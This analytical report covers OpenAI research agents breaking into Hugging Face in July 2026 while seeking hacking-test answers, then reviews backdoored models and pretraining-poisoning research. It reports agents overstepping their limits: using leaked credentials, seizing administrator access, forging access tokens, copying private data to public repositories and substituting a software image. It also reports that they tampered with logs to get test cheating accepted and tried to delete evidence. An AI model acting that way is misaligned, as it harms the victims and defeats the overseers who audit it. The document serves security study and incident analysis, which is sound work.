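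A day later OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, with credentials that the accounts' owners had accidentally left public. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. Modal, which rents out computing power, was one company that came forward. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then edited its report to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The agents had taken over a program that a Modal customer was running there.

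Hugging Face also toned down its description of the customer content. An earlier text, which skybrian copied, called it "challenge solutions stored in five datasets". In the corrected version, Hugging Face says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates this edit to 30 July. He also notes a correction to the duration: the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the part inside Hugging Face took about two and a half.

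At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had coordinated the attack through a shared message board, and described how agents had later broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 26 August it published the 37-page technical report it had promised, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page assessment, according to Fortune (2026).

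OpenAI's report widened the damage estimate again. It gave the number of Hugging Face machines and code repositories involved, and revealed that agents had copied private data into public places. It also disclosed that in May, agents in unrelated training work had found six users' access tokens on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier episodes mainly as missed warnings, but they also matter for the assessment, because a search of Hugging Face's records limited to July would miss them.

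The METR and Redwood assessment added little about damage, which it was not intended to measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and took no payment, according to Redwood Research. Their work provides independent evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but it is not an independent inspection of Hugging Face's systems.

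### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report contains the fullest public inventory of what was reached. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, the programs that process datasets on the site, and took full control of at least one of the machines running them. They also gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of computers managed as a unit. The agents went from a single worker to this level of access in under 13 hours.

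The two companies' accounts differ on how much access one stolen credential gave. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of that timeline, says a configuration error had given a shared account administrator rights over several clusters. OpenAI gives a narrower description of what seems to be the same credential, which its agent used to list about 54 systems and get a read-only inventory of one cluster. Both accounts can be right if Hugging Face was describing what the credential allowed and OpenAI was describing what the agent did with it. The agent's actions matter more for assessing the damage, but Hugging Face had to decide what to rebuild based on what the credential allowed.

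The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system. Dubach reports that the company's controls blocked 84 operations against the stores that held credentials and cluster keys, but that the agents read one file of secrets containing 136 keys. They also obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign access passes, which let them make new passes that its systems accepted as genuine. Even if the company had cancelled the stolen passes, the agents could have made more until it replaced the signing key.

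The customer content was mostly material for hacking tests. OpenAI lists a private 16-megabyte archive from CyberGym, a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file in a user's account, ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models, and a small number of rows from another private dataset. It does not match these items to the five datasets on Hugging Face's list, so outsiders cannot check whether the two lists agree. Either list contradicts a claim published by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, that according to Hugging Face the intruder took no user data.

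The agents put some of this private material into public repositories, where other agents could fetch it. They encrypted the CyberGym archive first, but OpenAI doesn't say that they encrypted everything. Others besides the agents that stole the data could therefore have read it. Outsiders did find some of what the agents left. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is based on more than 500 items from public repositories.

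| Part of Hugging Face | Access the agents gained | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset workers | Ran commands on 41 | Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines |
| Internal clusters | Administrator-level rights | Agents started programs of their own in at least two |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and could change code | One draft change, which nobody merged |
| Internal database | Read it | No changes or bulk copying found |
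| Customer datasets | Read five that appeared to be linked to the tests | Agents copied some private material into public repositories |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Could publish through some users' accounts | No tampering found |
| Container images and packages | Could change code in the repositories | Published copies matched the expected ones |

Spaces are small web applications that people host on the site. An intruder who altered a popular model or package could have harmed people far beyond Hugging Face, so the last two rows matter most to people outside the company.

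### How Hugging Face checked what had not changed

Investigators have to reconstruct what an intruder did before they can show what it left alone. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence for this. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside server they had been working from, and compared them with its platform's records. It reconstructed 17,613 actions this way, according to *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, its animated replay of the attack.

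That number measures the amount of evidence and is a poor guide to the damage. Forlini reports that most of the actions failed. noze's daily figures show that 4,914 actions, more than a quarter of the total, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on the 11th.

The second check compared the digests of Hugging Face's published container images and packages with their expected values. A digest is a fingerprint of a file's contents. According to noze, the digests matched. This is strong evidence that nobody swapped a finished file, but weaker evidence that nobody changed the code earlier or tampered with the build. In those cases the build system would have calculated the digest from the altered version, as happened with the SolarWinds backdoor.

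Hugging Face was in a better position than SolarWinds because the agents were in its systems for less than three days. SolarWinds' intruders had been inside for well over a year when the company found out. Anything Hugging Face built before 11 July is a reliable reference, and only the code and files that changed during the intrusion need closer inspection.

Public models and datasets are harder to check, because users upload them and Hugging Face has no reference copy. The site keeps a history of each repository, so an investigator can look for unexpected versions. But on 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could publish to the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. A version uploaded with one of those credentials would look like the owner's work. An investigator would need other evidence to tell who uploaded it, such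 as the network address it came from or whether the owner remembers uploading it.

Hugging Face also cancelled the credentials it knew the agents had touched, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their own tokens. These steps limit future harm but do not reveal what anyone did with the old credentials. Rebuilding systems likewise limits future harm without showing what happened earlier. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance (2026), says on the SANS website that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of test code in many places, and investigators could not tell them from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding was safer than trying to judge each piece, but wiping a machine can destroy evidence unless investigators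 copy its disks first.

### The limits of a clean result

In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had "verified" the container images and packages as clean, but it was careful to say only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces. The value of the second finding depends on how likely the search was to detect tampering if there had been any.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance of tampering as it looked before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would have detected it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that tampering took place although nobody found any is:

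p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and a search finds nothing. If the search would catch nine cases in ten, the remaining chance is about 1 per cent. If it would catch only half, the chance is just over 5 per cent. If the logs searched were empty, the chance is still 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same words can be strong reassurance about a package with a known fingerprint and weaker reassurance about a model that somebody could have changed with its owner's token.

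The chance of detection depends on the logs, and Hugging Face's were good but incomplete. The 17,600 actions are only those it was "able to recover". The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later found by decoding that traffic. If Hugging Face had stopped after the scan, it would have cancelled too few keys, but it could still have truthfully said that it had replaced every stolen credential it knew of. Investigators decoded most, but not all, of the disguised material.

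The agents also tried to delete evidence, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published on 25 September. Greenblatt's summary of the METR and Redwood investigation (2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept their cheating. That attempt concerned OpenAI's test and not Hugging Face's records, but it shows that the agents were sometimes willing to alter logs, so an investigator cannot assume that every gap in the records has an innocent explanation.

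The Swarm traces investigators worked only from public information. They followed links that the agents had left on the internet and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code, some of which contained Hugging Face keys. The links had stayed public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used links of this kind but did not know about these ones until the investigators reported them on 21 September. It told the investigators that it already had the material in the code and had cancelled all the keys in July.

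The difference between the 80,000 pieces of code and the 17,600 actions does not show how much of the attack Hugging Face missed, because agents may have prepared the same script many times or never run it, and some of the code concerned OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face's answer is right, the discovery did not change the damage estimate. But it shows that a careful investigation by the victim, with help from OpenAI and outside specialists, had not located everything the agents left in public. Anyone who found the link could also have tried to use a key after the agents posted it and before Hugging Face cancelled it, though there is no report that anyone did.

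Repeated accounts of Hugging Face's source code review can overstate what it found. According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to the code), branches or workflow changes, while Dubach says it found none that *shipped*. OpenAI reported a month later that on 13 July an agent had modified a private Hugging Face repository and proposed the change as a draft, which set off an automated test run. The draft was then closed, its branch was deleted, and nothing reached a release. This is consistent with Dubach's wording, but it contradicts noze's unless the review covered only what remained after the deletion.

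Accounts of what happened to the internal database also differ. In Dubach's account, Hugging Face found no bulk copying and no changes from the machines it examined, while noze's says network records "rule out" bulk copying. Such records can come close to ruling it out, since moving a large database generates a lot of traffic, but they cannot exclude the theft of a few valuable rows. OpenAI confirms that its agents sent back limited results from the database.

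Tampering with public models seems unlikely. The agents were looking for test answers, and altering somebody's model would not have helped them get any. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud service in a trial mode, which reports what a request would do without carrying it out. This is good evidence against sabotage but weaker evidence against subtle changes, since the agents did alter code and start programs when that seemed useful.

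A more worrying case occurred in OpenAI's own systems, where from 9 July an agent made an internal store supply the agent's software image under the name of a trusted one to pass the test. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the substitute. Still, these agents were willing to tamper with a supply chain when it brought them closer to an answer. An aversion to tampering therefore cannot explain the clean result at Hugging Face.

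No outside body has published a full inspection of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face worked with forensic specialists, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help confirm what the models had done on both companies' networks. These checks are useful, but the public has only the companies' summaries of them. The strongest independent support for the companies' accounts is that OpenAI and Hugging Face separately found the same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account before sharing their findings. That match would be hard to explain if either company had badly misread its evidence.

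### AI models that would not read the evidence

Hugging Face wanted AI to do much of the forensic work, because reading 17,000 disguised actions by hand would have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models available only through their makers' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work, according to Forlini.

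The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. They used it to decode the agents' disguised code, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from misleading activity. Hugging Face says this took hours. Because the company ran the model itself, the stolen credentials in the evidence never left its systems, which would have been a reason to do so even if the commercial models had handled the requests.

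The refusals probably made little difference to the final damage estimate. Hugging Face had found a substitute by the time of its first announcement, though no published account gives the number of hours it lost. The company hosts AI models and has the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. A hospital or a small software firm in the same position might have had to wait for hired specialists while an intruder's keys still worked.

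The filters are defensible, as Hugging Face acknowledged. A provider that receives malicious code and a request to explain it cannot easily tell whether the sender is a victim or the attacker, and anyone can claim to be investigating a break-in. Verifying defenders in advance partly solves this problem. OpenAI runs such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it, but only after the intrusion. Lee advises choosing and testing an open-weight model before an incident, which is sensible for organisations that can afford to run one.

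Using AI for the reconstruction also adds a source of error. The records contained the agents' running commentary and fragments of test code that resembled an attack, so a model reading them could mistake a plan for something that happened, or dismiss a real step as noise. Hugging Face reduced this risk by matching the agents' logs against its own, since a command that ran on its machines should appear in both. This check is less useful for events that one set of records failed to capture.

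### Small losses and no published cost

Nobody has reported that the intrusion stopped Hugging Face's service, cost any customer money or led to a later break-in with the stolen keys. In the terms used for the earlier cases, it was a severe confirmed compromise with slight realised harm. The permanent losses are the private code in four repositories and the private test material. Losing the test material may be awkward for the people who maintain the tests, because a test can't fairly measure a model that has been exposed to the answers.

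The agents at Hugging Face did much less damage relative to their access than the attackers in the Trivy campaign, where a single stolen key led to the publication of the European Commission's data. The agents held keys to several cloud environments and could change source code. An extortion group with the same access for the same two and a half days could have copied far more private data or locked the company out of its own machines. As with the XZ backdoor, this averted harm does not belong in a total of losses.

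Neither company appears to have published a cost. The closest figure is Lee's statement that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, but estimating the cost of that work would require knowing how many machines were involved and how much of the work was automatic. Staff time, outside investigators and delayed projects would add to the cost.

The intrusion also made work for users, whom Hugging Face advised to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. If 100,000 users (an invented number) each spent ten minutes on this, that would total nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Many people ignore such advice, but no estimate based on the two companies' accounts would include the time users did spend.

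OpenAI may have lost more than Hugging Face did. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised cluster and its storage, removed from its research environment the software store that the agents had abused, and cut off outside network access for research jobs. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with the models derived from it. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so training it was presumably expensive. It has not said what it spent or how much of the research it can recover.

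## Malicious and altered AI models: how damage would spread and be undone

Hugging Face found no sign that the July 2026 intruder had tampered with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An attacker could harm people through a model in two ways. The simpler is to put ordinary malicious code in the download, much as in a malicious npm package. The other is to change what the model has learned, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger makes it do something its user never asked for. Criminals already use the first method, with few known victims. Researchers have made the second work in laboratories, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of it harming users of a popular model.

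### Malicious code in model downloads

In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face posed as OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model. Users who followed its instructions ran a program that, on Windows, stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

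HiddenLayer thinks the download and like counts were both "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. It is only indirect for the downloads, though anyone who faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. Downloading the files also did nothing by itself, since the user had to run the program on a Windows machine. HiddenLayer gives no number of victims, and it can't be estimated from the 244,000 downloads. Three months later, *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) listed those downloads among the year's major exposures without mentioning that they might be fake.

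The security company JFrog reported a smaller case on 24 November 2026, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent, working for somebody JFrog could not identify, uploaded a fake model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it. The agent then tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no other victim. Two of the repositories were finished fake models, nine were test uploads, and two appear from their names to have been stores for stolen data. Hugging Face had given no warning about the second fake model, so quick removal probably did more than scanning to prevent other victims.

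Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The resulting article, Düzgün (2026), *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, calls these downloads victims in its title, but correctly states in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

Two of the five models carried a Windows trojan in a part of the file that programs for running models ignore. According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), they were uploaded on 22 and 24 November. On the 26th the uploader changed their chat templates, the short scripts, stored with the models, that arrange each conversation before the model processes it. The new templates made the models begin their answers with a command that would start the trojan if the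 user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that these two models had 1,946 of the downloads, and that copies from before the 26th contained the trojan but nothing to start it. Some of the supposed victims therefore had a version that could not yet have harmed them.

This case does not fully match either method. The model's behaviour changed but its weights (the numbers set during training) did not, so checking the weights alone would have found nothing wrong.

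Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but all five used one file format, GGUF. Faisal says only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. A scan on a single day also misses anything the site has already removed, including the fake OpenAI model and JFrog's 13 repositories. The largest recent count is even less informative about models. In December JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages promoting fake game cheats, but The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) notes that these pages were advertisements for malware and that the number of infected machines is unknown.

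### How little training data can plant a behaviour

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. They then post-train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into the pretraining data without breaking into any system.

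The best-known measurement of how much text it takes to poison a model comes from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size.

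The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, a bigger training set does not make a model harder to tamper with. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would give large models more protection.

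News about "250 documents" can easily leave out the result's limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small compared with the leading ones.

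*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and did include post-training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a stranger's program whenever a task involved a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could occur in the company's ordinary work, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything.

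When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was malicious, the largest model produced the dangerous command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The average success rate per attempt could have been as low as 8 per cent. Counting any success in 32 attempts is reasonable for a widely used agent, which would encounter the trigger many times, but it does not measure the chance that a given user is harmed on a given occasion.

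The 92.7 per cent result also took far more than 250 documents. The study's smallest dose was 2,500 documents, one two-hundredth of the main dose, which implies that the main dose was about half a million. At the smallest dose, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the behaviour appeared on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents were short, so they contained about as much text as Souly's 250 (some 500,000 word-sized pieces against 420,000). A dose of that size barely worked for a harmful action that has to survive post-training.

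Larger models were easier to affect. At the main dose, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. That's a reasonable worry, but results from three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, are limited evidence about much larger models.

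### Whether further training removes it

The further training used to adapt a model does not necessarily remove malicious behaviour. In Hu's largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a model that had learned to leak its confidential instructions. After the model was trained to sort news articles, the leak still worked about 40 per cent of the time.

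Other work suggests the same. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes hidden behaviours that remained highly active after further training on other data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that a robot-control model could keep a hidden behaviour after its users had trained it for their own purposes. But researchers in this field set out to build alterations that last, and the ones that fail are less likely to be published. The experiments therefore show that a hidden behaviour can survive, but not how likely this is when an intruder plants one in a hurry.

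Ordinary quality tests are nearly useless for finding an altered model. Hu's altered 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The altered model in *MetaBackdoor* sorted news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for the clean model.

Investigators who know the trigger have a much better test, since Hu's clean models never produced the dangerous command. Even so, they could miss a weak behaviour. If it appears on 1.4 per cent of requests, as with the smallest dose, and they try 100 requests 32 times each, there is a 24 per cent chance that all 3,200 attempts look clean. If they did not know the trigger, they would have to guess it from everything a user might type or a file might contain.

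Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. These checks work whatever the trigger is, but they protect only the organisations that use them, and they would not help with a model that only gives bad advice and runs no commands.

### From a base model to its descendants

A base model is one that other people adapt. They may train it further (fine-tuning), compress it to run on cheaper machines (quantization), attach a small separately trained file (an adapter) or blend it with another model (a merge). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees of these adaptations from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

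One of their trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 13 as compressed copies and five as fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned versions, had descendants, and the other 128 models in the tree all came through them. An attacker who altered IBM's original could reach the whole tree, but altering just one of these two lesser-known models might be enough to reach most of it.

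Downloads are concentrated too. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that one model, which helps programs search text by meaning, had 255.4 million downloads in a July 2026 snapshot. These figures count file retrievals, so repeated fetching inflates them as it does npm's totals. Concentration also helps defenders, because a hub can watch 200 models far more closely than three million.

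There is no agreed count of a model's descendants. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). It may be including models on other sites, or models whose makers never recorded where they came from. The second group could be large, since *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

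Either total would greatly exaggerate what an intruder could reach by breaking into a hub, because altering a base model does not change descendants already made from the clean files. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in 2026. If an intruder had altered every Qwen model on the site and nobody had noticed for a week, about 1,260 to 1,470 new public derivatives could have inherited the change, or roughly 1 per cent of the existing family. That figure excludes people who downloaded the models that week without publishing anything. A behaviour planted during the original training could reach every descendant, because they all started from the altered weights.

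An invented example of this second case shows how the damage might spread. A base model has 1,000 users and four descendants. The trigger produces the hidden behaviour 90 per cent of the time in the base model and its compressed copy. It does so 40 per cent of the time in the fine-tuned versions, as in the *MetaBackdoor* test. One user in 100 encounters the trigger a single time.

| Version | Users | Behaviour appears when triggered | Expected victims |
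|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,000 | 90% | 9 |
| Compressed copy of the base | 6,000 | 90% | 54 |
| Fine-tuned version for customer service | 500 | 40% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned version for programming | 1,500 | 40% | 6 |
| Compressed copy of the programming version | 3,000 | 40% | 12 |
| Total | 12,000 | | 83 |

Nine of the 83 victims use the base model directly, so an estimate based on its user count would miss most of the harm. But only 83 of the 12,000 exposed users become victims, because the trigger is rare. If one user in ten encountered the trigger, there would be 830 victims. As with the XZ backdoor, the estimate depends more on what the attacker is assumed to want than on the number of copies.

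### Recalling a model

When npm withdraws an infected package, most users can recover by going back to the previous version. If an intruder replaces a model's files on a hub, recall starts in much the same way. The hub restores the earlier files, and the model's direct users download them again.

Models derived from the altered one need more work, and how much depends on how they were made. The maker of a compressed copy can repeat the compression from the clean files, which is mostly automatic. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights and may work on the restored version, though its maker would need to test it. A fine-tuned model contains the altered weights, mixed with what it learned afterwards, so the surest repair is to retrain it from the clean base. That requires the original data, the settings and time on suitable hardware. The maker of a merged model needs clean versions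 of every affected ingredient before merging them again.

Many makers will be unable to do this or won't bother. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have descriptions that mention automatic generation. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model in 2024 may no longer have the data or any interest in the project.

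In the example, the publisher can warn its 1,000 direct users and the makers of versions that name the base as their parent. If the compressed copy of the programming model named no parent, a search of the records would miss 3,000 of the 12,000 users. If the customer-service model's maker no longer maintained it, its 500 users would get a warning but no repaired version.

New tools can partly replace the missing records by comparing weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that can determine which of two related models came first. In a test on compressed versions of three complete families, it found the original model in each and put all 37 parent–child pairs in the right order when it could use all its reference models. It can usually place a merged model below the family's original model, but it does not identify which models were merged. *modelDNA* is designed to estimate that.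 Such tools would make a recall list far more complete, but they establish only descent, so somebody would still have to test each descendant for the hidden behaviour.

They also need access to the weights, which is not available for private copies. Hugging Face's August report states that its figures do not measure private deployments, according to news.baeke.info (2026). A registry cannot track private copies of ordinary software either, but a company can usually search its own systems for a bad package by name and version, because its dependency lists record both. A company that fine-tuned a model two years ago and saved it under a new name may have no original name or version to search for.

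Even a small recall can be incomplete. Hugging Face disabled November's five malicious models, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. Disabling a repository also leaves the files on the computers of everyone who already downloaded them.

If the model learned the hidden behaviour during pretraining, there may be no clean version to restore. The publisher would have to find and remove the documents responsible and retrain the model, or try to train the behaviour out. Souly's experiment suggests that further training on clean data may eventually remove the behaviour in some cases, but a publisher that doesn't know the trigger could not tell when it was gone.

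### What file hashes and signatures catch

Defenders already have tools for detecting altered files. A file's hash, the kind of fingerprint Hugging Face used to check its packages in July, changes if even one weight changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. If an intruder replaced a famous model on Hugging Face, the model's publisher and thousands of users would have clean copies with a different hash, and any of them could expose the change in minutes. Users can also set their programs to fetch one exact version of a model, so a later replacement never reaches them.

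This is a good defence against the danger that the July intrusion raised. An intruder who quietly replaced a popular model would risk being caught, provided somebody compares the hashes. The defence is weaker for the many obscure models that nobody else has kept a copy of.

Hashes and signatures cannot show that a file was already malicious when it was hashed or signed. JFrog found that a fake download page for one of the December game cheats displayed a checksum, a kind of hash, that matched its malware. The match proved only that visitors were getting the advertised file. Similarly, a publisher whose training data contained malicious documents would sign the resulting model in good faith. SolarWinds' customers had the same problem in 2020, when the company's genuine updates contained the SVR's code.

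The account's owner may also be the attacker. When the uploader of the November trojans changed the chat templates, the files' hashes changed, as they would after any legitimate update. Someone who had pinned the earlier version would have avoided the new template but would still have had the trojan on disk.

Descendants cause the most trouble, because fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose. Every fine-tuned model has a new hash, and comparing it with the base model's shows only that somebody trained it. An obvious change in behaviour isn't suspicious either on a site where people openly make such changes. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety limits removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The five malicious models of November were also advertised as "uncensored", so the people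 who downloaded them expected a model that behaved differently from the original.

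## Which comparisons hold for the Hugging Face intrusion

In August 2026 Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA), called the Hugging Face intrusion the most consequential hack since the Morris worm of 1988. He was not ranking hacks by damage. The claim would be absurd on that measure, because NotPetya stopped ports and vaccine production, while OpenAI's agents copied some private code and test material and, as far as anyone has reported, never interrupted the site.

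### What Joyce claimed

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Joyce said he had to go back to the Morris worm for an equivalent in "how it's going to change the way we think our infrastructure", according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). The headline omits this explanation of what he meant by "consequential". ExecutiveGov took its summary from Nextgov, so it does not independently confirm his wording.

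He was also making a forecast. He spoke less than three weeks after Hugging Face's first notice and three weeks before OpenAI published its inventory of what the agents had reached, so nobody could have added up the losses yet.

Joyce had expected language models to help criminals mainly with deceptive emails and faked media, and he admitted he was wrong. He now thinks attackers work at machine speed while defenders still wait for people to read alerts and approve updates. Dave Luber, who succeeded him at the NSA, added that ransomware gangs could soon acquire more previously unknown software flaws, which mostly well-funded states used five years ago.

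Other commentators were nearly as emphatic. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the intrusion as the warning defenders had feared. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point and the first known cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had already got into other organisations' systems weakened the claim that it was the first. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, told Nextgov it was "an inflection point" (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026). He sits on OpenAI's board, so he isn't a neutral judge of how remarkable its models are.

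Joyce's ranking leaves out some strong rivals, even as a claim about thinking. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days, and by the end of that month pipeline operators faced their first compulsory federal cybersecurity rules. Officials had also begun to change their minds about AI before July 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that the leading models could transform hacking and defence within months. Joyce is right only if the intrusion leads to changes that would not have happened anyway.

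### The cases side by side

| Case | Reach | Confirmed victims | Damage | How it spread | Aim | Reversible? | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Two kinds of machine on a network of 60,000 | Probably low thousands of machines | Overloaded computers | By itself | Show weak security | Mostly, within days | CERT |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Most companies doing business in Ukraine | No full count; eight listed companies lost $1.8 billion | Wiped computers, halted work | Software update, then by itself | Destruction | Computers yes, lost output no | New insurance exclusions |
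| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations | Secrets read | Genuine updates, then chosen targets | Spying | No | Executive Order 14028, since weakened |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Test and rolling versions of Linux | None known | Lost time | Stopped before stable releases | Unknown, probably spying | Yes | Changed attitudes, some new tools |
| npm worms, 2025–26 | Packages with billions of monthly downloads | Hundreds of packages; some 2,500 Trust Wallet users | Stolen keys, $8.5 million | By itself, through publishing keys | Theft | Packages yes, secrets no | Stricter publishing rules |
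| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | Over 119,000 LiteLLM downloads; Trivy unknown | European Commission, Mercor and others | Stolen keys and personal data | From one stolen key to the next | Theft and extortion | No | Stolen keys still in use |
| GitHub, May 2026 | Internal code | GitHub | About 3,800 repositories copied | Did not spread | Sale of the data | No | New signing key |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal systems; some users' publishing accounts | Hugging Face, five customer datasets, four accounts elsewhere | Private code and test material copied | Agents moved between systems | Test answers | Systems yes, copied data no | Lawsuits; otherwise too early |

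In terms of damage, the Hugging Face intrusion most resembles the theft of GitHub's code two months earlier, though the two are rarely compared. In both cases an intruder got into a developer platform's internal systems and copied private code, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with what customers download. The agents copied four code repositories from Hugging Face and were not trying to sell them. The GitHub thieves took roughly a thousand times as many and advertised them for sale. If damage were what made the July intrusion important, the GitHub theft would deserve at least as much attention.

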